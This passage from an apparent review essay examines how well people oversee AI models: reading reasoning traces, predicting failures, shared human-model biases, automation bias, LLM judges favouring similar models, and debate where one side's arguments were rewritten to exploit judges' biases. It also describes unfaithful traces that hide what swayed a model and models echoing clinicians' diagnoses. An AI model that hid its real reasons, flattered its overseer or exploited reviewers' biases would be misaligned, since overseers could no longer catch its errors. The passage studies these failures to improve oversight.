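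The 80 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and earned a bonus for doing well. On average they answered 29% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant reached 48%. Scientific education, familiarity with AI and time spent on a question made no detectable difference. Pooling their answers helped only a little, as the most popular choice was right on about 40% of questions. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing.

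These participants could surely understand the text and check the arithmetic, so the experiment separates those abilities from the ability to tell what caused a step. How much it shows about this last ability depends on the removal test, which establishes whether the model would have written something else next if one sentence had been missing, a narrower question than the one an overseer wants answered.

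One limitation of the test is that it can miss the model's use of information that appears in more than one place. In a problem about sheep, the target sentence says that if Seattle has 20, Charleston must have 4 times 20. The most popular choice was an earlier sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. Deleting that sentence had no effect, but the fact was still available in the problem and just before the target, where the trace repeats it. Participants who chose the earlier sentence got the question wrong, although they may well have been right about which fact the model used.

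The test can also count a trivial change as an important one. In another problem, deleting a sentence led the model to calculate 25% of 16 by multiplying by 0.25 instead of dividing by 4, which gives the same result. Levy and colleagues looked at the next sentence, not the final answer. And when two ways of continuing are almost equally probable, deleting filler may change which one the model picks, as perhaps happened with James's sprints.

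They also didn't give participants the same task with a person's thoughts. People might be just as bad at telling which of someone else's thoughts led to the next, in which case the difficulty would not be specific to machines. The result is good evidence that readers can't work out how sentences in these traces depend on one another, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand why the model gave its answer.

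Human-like wording is a poor guide to how a model reasons. Tang and colleagues found that their model, trained without human examples of reasoning, still wrote of having a "brain fart" and of deciding to "wing it". They suspect that it picked up such phrases from internet forums during pretraining. A base model learns from its pretraining text how people describe their thinking, so it will use those descriptions whether or not they fit its own reasoning.

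### Guessing where a model will fail

An overseer with too little time to check every answer has to guess which ones need checking. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) show that the accuracy of such guesses can matter more than how much a model knows. In their example, one model can only do arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. A user correctly sees what the first model can do and gives it 100 arithmetic questions, which it answers correctly. The same user concludes that the second model is good at mathematics in general, and gives it 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. It gets the 100 single-variable questions wrong, although it can do everything the first model can and more.

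To see how people draw such conclusions, they collected 18,972 judgments about pairs of questions from 79 tests. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and then revised their estimate. Most random pairs led to no revision, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that did. Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones. The researchers also trained a small language model to predict these revisions, and used it to estimate how confident people would be in eight models' answers. They scored this confidence, b, as follows:

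score = b if the answer is right, or α × (1 − b) if it is wrong

They then divided the total by the highest possible score. A large α represents a user for whom trusting a wrong answer is much worse than passing up a right one. When α is 1, the user relies on a model if they are at least 50% confident in its answer, and when α is 99, they need to be at least 99% confident.

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at 99% (0.379). Alpaca, a small and far less capable model, had the best score at 99%, but the gap was small (0.392 to 0.379). With such a large α, the score is roughly people's average doubt about the answers a model gets wrong, so they would be a little over 60% confident in either model's wrong answers. GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes, but dividing by the highest possible score hides that advantage. The result therefore shows that people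 are no better at spotting GPT-4's mistakes in advance, not that a cautious user is safer with Alpaca. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

In a smaller test with chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues found that people were better at predicting whether another person would answer correctly than whether a language model would. The more confident participants were that a person would answer correctly, the more often that person did. The relationship was less clear for language models.

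Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that this happens because people assume that what is hard for them is hard for a machine. They therefore infer a great deal from an AI's failure on a task that people find easy, or its success on one that people find hard. This is sensible when judging humans, because someone who can't do simple sums is unlikely to be good at calculus. But a machine that fails an easy task may still be good at most others, and people in the experiments made the errors about AI that this explanation predicts. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found a related mistake in which people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

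This is the strongest point in favor of human-like models. If the same questions were hard for a model and for people, these assumptions would be correct and people could guess where the model would fail. Some models come fairly close to this on everyday reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people's accuracy with that of several models and found that small changes to a question often caused both to fail. The best match was gemma-4-12b, whose accuracy across question categories correlated with people's at 0.89.

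That model was right only 61% of the time, while people averaged 71%. A more accurate model in the same family matched people's overall accuracy but was not the best predictor of which questions they found hard. The predictability also disappears if training removes the mistakes that people make and leaves others. Developers would be unlikely to keep the human mistakes just to make a model predictable, since its answers would still be wrong.

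An AI can sound human without failing on the same tasks as humans, and sounding human may do harm. An earlier abstract by Raux and Dreyfuss, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), describes a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Users lost more trust after an unhelpful answer if it was unlike what a person would have said, even though it was no less informative than other unhelpful answers. The researchers conclude that making an AI seem human can backfire because it encourages people to judge it by human standards that don't apply.

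Reading a model's explanations can help people predict what it will do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. For example, after seeing whether the model said a cheetah could outrun a car, someone might have to predict what it would say about a sports car. Participants made one prediction before seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and another after seeing it. The explanation was either step-by-step reasoning or a justification written after the answer.

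The explanations made predictions more accurate, both for people and for two language models. The models' accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points on average for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger one, though the gain depended on how the researchers had varied the question. For these two models, justifications written after the answer helped at least as much as step-by-step reasoning. An explanation can therefore help predict a model's answers even if it was written too late to have caused the one it explains.

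### Correct but unfamiliar reasoning

Insisting on human-like reasoning could mean giving up a right answer that a model reaches in a way no person would. One example is the shortest solutions to a Rubik's cube, which Griffiths contrasts with human methods. Anyone can check such a solution by making the moves and looking at the cube, even if they can't follow the reasoning behind it.

Mathematicians can do the same with proofs. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A person who trusts the program only needs to understand the theorem, which is usually much shorter than the proof. They still need to understand the theorem because the program can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant.

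The Kepler conjecture is a well-known case. In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, but it relied on so much computer calculation that the referees could not fully verify it. Hales then led a team that completed a formal proof in 2014, which was verified with proof assistants. Someone who gets lost in the argument therefore still has good reason to believe the result. How the author of a proof, human or machine, came up with it doesn't affect whether its steps are valid, so the second ability is unnecessary as well.

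Mathematicians still want to follow proofs, because a proof often contains ideas that work elsewhere, and someone who knows only that a theorem is true can't use them. A journal could therefore let authors submit machine-found proofs, but ask them to explain the ideas themselves.

Such a rule would require people to understand a proof without requiring machines to reason like humans. An author may study a model's unfamiliar proof, work out why it succeeds, and explain it in familiar terms. This is the same kind of translation as summarizing a DeepSeek-R1 trace, with the advantage that the author can compare the translation with a proof known to be correct.

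### Judgments that no program can check

A proof checker needs a precise statement and a complete set of rules for valid steps. The question of whether a patient should have an operation has neither. The answer depends partly on how the patient weighs an early risk against later years of life, and no rule determines that. New facts can also overturn a good argument for surgery, whereas they can't invalidate a correct proof. For example, "She is healthy enough for surgery, so she should have it" may be sensible advice until the doctor learns that she has a blood disorder.

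A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether advice was good. If a patient dies in an operation that 90% survive, the advice to operate may still have been right, and nobody can see what would have happened without the operation. A long record of similar cases can help, provided people agree on the goal. Users of the one-number flu rule can trust it because its forecasts were accurate, even if they don't know why it works, but someone deciding whether to settle an unusual lawsuit has no such record.

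A program can still check parts of a judgment, such as whether a 7.8% chance of cancer follows from a base rate of 1% and the test's error rates. But it can't determine whether 1% is the right base rate for a woman who saw a doctor because she had found a lump. The overseer has to read the trace and notice that assumption. Human-like presentation is most useful here, because assumptions are easier to notice when the model states them in plain language, as a careful doctor would.

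It is also where an unfaithful trace does the most damage. Suppose a model recommends surgery because the question gave survival figures, but its trace lists only medical reasons. Each reason may be true and relevant, so an overseer who checks them one by one will find nothing wrong. Asking the same question with mortality figures would reveal the problem, but an overseer would do this only if they suspected that the wording matters. If the survival figures swayed the overseer too, they may not think to ask.

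## When the model and its overseer share a bias

Overseers can stop only the errors they notice. If a model recommends surgery because the outcomes were presented as survival rates rather than death rates, a doctor with the same bias may approve the advice. The doctor would probably stop a more unusual mistake, such as a dose a hundred times too high. The harm a supervised model does therefore depends on which errors it makes as well as how many.

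### Which errors get through

The share of cases with an unnoticed error is

unnoticed errors = model's error rate × share of its errors that the overseer misses

Of two hypothetical models, model A makes only the kinds of errors that people also make, and model B makes only kinds that people rarely make.

| | Error rate | Errors the overseer misses | Unnoticed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6% | 90% | 5.4% |
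| Model B | 20% | 20% | 4.0% |

Model A is wrong less than a third as often as model B, yet more of its errors reach users. Its accuracy still has some value, because model B's overseer has to catch and correct an error in 16% of cases, compared with 0.6% for model A, and may tire of doing so.

This ranking assumes that people tend to miss errors they are prone to themselves, but they may be better at catching those errors. A doctor who has learned about framing effects may watch for them, while an invented reference in a fluent paragraph looks like any other reference. If the overseer misses only 20% of the familiar errors and 90% of the unfamiliar ones, the rate of undetected errors is 1.2% for model A and 18% for model B. Since model B errs 3.3 times as often, the human-like model A is more dangerous only if the overseer misses its errors more than 3.3 times as often as model B's.

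### How far the errors overlap

One way to measure how much errors overlap is to have people and a model answer the same cases separately. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals do this before adopting a model. In its invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician alone is wrong in 8% of cases, the model alone in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%, of cases. The example's 1.5% is about twice that.

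Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a common measure called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, the model and its overseer agree when both are right or both are wrong, and expected agreement is the rate that independent errors would produce. In the hospital example, observed agreement is 86% and expected agreement is 84.4%, so k is 0.10. Shared errors are twice as common as they would be by chance, yet a k so close to zero looks reassuring. Counting shared errors directly is more informative, but it takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the expected number. Even a pair with independent errors would pass their test only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases, and 60% of the time with 20,000.

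Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with those of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 2,133 written cases. Each model listed up to five diagnoses per case, and the right one was missing in 34 to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician had listed it in 30 to 38% of those cases, so physicians could often have supplied what a model missed. But their errors also overlapped, since physicians missed the right diagnosis in 49% of all cases and in 62 to 70% of the cases that a model missed.

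Some cases are hard for everyone, so errors coincide even without a shared bias. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were less likely than two models to favour the same wrong diagnosis. A doctor overseeing a model therefore has a reason to look again when their answers differ, even if both are wrong.

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 40 cases. The model missed only four, and each of those was also missed by a majority of senior physicians and a majority of intermediate physicians. If the model's errors had fallen at random, there would have been only about a 3% chance that all four were among the 17 cases that a majority of senior physicians missed. Four cases are very few, but the pattern matches model A's, with a low error rate and errors that most reviewers would also have made.

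People who make an error may still notice it in someone else's answer. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, whether these were false statements or omissions. The experiment did not compare familiar errors with unfamiliar ones, so it cannot show which version of the illustration is more accurate.

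### Relying on wrong advice

People may also defer to the machine and accept an error they would not have made themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

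| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Language models have a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

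Both experiments compare wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice. Part of each gap may therefore come from lacking correct advice rather than from being misled.

Seeing a model's reasoning does not necessarily protect people from its bias. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a biased response often kept their answer or changed it for the worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. Models can also defer to clinicians. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but 3% when it answered first. A model and its overseer may therefore make independent errors when tested separately but not when they work together.

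Human-like models may make this worse. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review by Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), reports that people use advice more when they see the adviser as similar to themselves, whether the adviser is a person or an AI with human features. But they hold past mistakes against an AI more than against a person. The first finding suggests that an overseer may check a model less carefully if its reasoning sounds like their own, though neither finding is about shared biases.

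### Sound content in the wrong words

A model can also trigger a bias that its own answers do not show. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, asked 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience to answer questions from the US medical licensing examination. They then read an analysis by one of eight models and could change their answer. Because everyone first answered without help, this design can distinguish between a model making people's answers worse and failing to improve them.

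Across 939 judgments, the analyses raised participants' accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%. On average across the models, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of judgments. Since 35% of the models' own answers were wrong, some of these participants were following bad advice. In 19 cases, though, the model's answer was right and the participant still changed a right answer to a wrong one. These cases made up 5.6% of the judgments in which both had been right at first.

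One participant gave up the right answer about a patient with earwax who could hear well, because the AI's analysis had mentioned undiagnosed hearing loss. Cheng and colleagues see this as a sign of loss aversion, since the analysis drew attention to a possible harm. In 58.9% of the explanations they coded, participants had deferred to the AI as an authority. But participants wrote these explanations after learning the correct answers, when it is easy to blame the analysis. The study also had no comparison group that read the same content in neutral wording, so some participants might have changed a right answer on a second look regardless of what they read.

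To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers gave each model the same set of neutrally worded claims to present. DeepSeek-V3.1 then played two readers, one following Bayes's rule and one with human biases. When Llama-3.1-8B had written the text, the Bayesian reader answered 80.1% of questions correctly and the biased reader 74.0%. With text by GPT-5.1, the scores were 92.3% and 91.9%, and with text by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the biased reader did slightly better than the Bayesian one. Wording therefore seems to matter mainly when small models choose it, although both readers were simulated and one was told to be biased. The human results are a warning that advice can mislead even when its conclusion is right, but they don't show how often wording is the cause.

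### When another model does the checking

Developers increasingly use one model to check another, which avoids human biases only if the checking model doesn't share the first one's errors. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

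They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern and reported that errors are especially similar among models from the same developer or with the same architecture. These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones could differ. Still, a developer who wants an independent check has to measure how much the judge's errors overlap with those of the model it judges, because choosing a stronger judge may increase the overlap.

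### Better reviewers

Training reviewers may not be enough to correct weaknesses in their judgment. All 44 physicians in the GPT-4o trial had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, but the wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. Amoei and colleagues also cite a trial in which teaching medical students to stop and reconsider their diagnoses did not reduce errors.

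Another option is to select reviewers who are less susceptible to the bias. The mammography results suggest that this could help, since the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, but even they were wrong more than half the time. Experience also did not keep physicians from being swayed by the wording of the lung cancer problem. A hospital that wants reviewers with little bias would do better to test candidates on planted errors than to rely on seniority.

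### Debate between models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a different remedy in 2018, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. The idea is that each model has a reason to expose the other's errors, including ones the judge would have missed, and that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one. Whether this works depends on the judge, so Irving and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that researchers must study human biases through experiments.

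In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments with 507 people. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological topics, and about half of the participants began with a false belief about their topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single model that argued for one answer changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The debate group started almost ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and the groups finished only about nine points apart. Combining several people's verdicts after the debate, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

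Debate may help least the judges who need it most. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose by 15.2% among judges with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% among sceptical judges, who had more errors to correct.

Debaters can also exploit the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length, without changing the facts of the story. This moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of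 six language models, so a typical attempt would probably have less effect.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed for each of the four stories, so the difference may have arisen because two of the stories were easier.

Carro and colleagues got mixed results when models were the judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. They also had panels of seven models discuss each debate before deciding. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of different models, but not in panels of copies of one model. In the panels of copies, models in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. This fits the idea that a second opinion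 helps only when it comes from a reasoner with different weaknesses.

### Knowing a bias from the inside

A defender of human-like models can reply that overseers understand the biases they share with a model. People know from experience that a confident tone is persuasive and that the first number they see influences their later estimates, so they can look for these effects in a model. They have no similar experience of a tendency to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions, or of framing effects opposite to people's own.

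The detective experiment offers some support. Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But only 30% identified it, even though the biases involved were ordinary human ones. Participants were also asked to identify the manipulated side after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

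People can know that a bias exists without noticing when it affects them. A doctor who can explain framing effects may still find a recommendation based on survival figures convincing, because nothing about it feels wrong. But this knowledge gives the doctor a reason to ask the model again with mortality figures. Familiarity with a bias is therefore more useful for designing checks than for judging answers directly.

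### Checks that do not rely on the reviewer

The simplest such check is to show the overseer both framings side by side. This is likely to work, because everyone chose the better gamble when Tversky and Kahneman combined the options that had misled people separately. Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022), in *BIASeD*, propose but do not test a more general version, in which AI systems model their users' biases and present information to reduce them. They also suggest using framing to make a model's explanations seem more trustworthy, and a system that can predict how wording affects its users could do either.

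A consistency check removes the human judge. A program puts the same question to the model in two equivalent wordings and compares the answers. If the question has one right answer and the model gives two different ones, at least one is wrong. A model that answers 10 of 100 such questions inconsistently has given at least 10 wrong answers out of 200, even if nobody knows which ones. Goel and colleagues recommend checks of this kind for models that evaluate other models.

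In the illustration, suppose a consistency check catches half of model A's errors before the overseer sees them. Errors then remain in 3% of cases, and the overseer misses 90% of them, so 2.7% of cases contain unnoticed errors, compared with 4% for model B. Catching just over a quarter of model A's errors would bring its rate of unnoticed errors down to model B's. The check is this effective because it doesn't share the overseer's bias.

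The check can still miss errors. A model that neglects the base rate under both wordings gives the same wrong answer twice and passes. Someone also has to decide which wordings are equivalent, and Gigerenzer would object that "90% survive" and "10% die" are not equivalent when a doctor chose the words. People therefore still have to use judgment when they design the check, but they can take their time, consult others and test the result on known errors, which a doctor reviewing one recommendation after another can rarely do.
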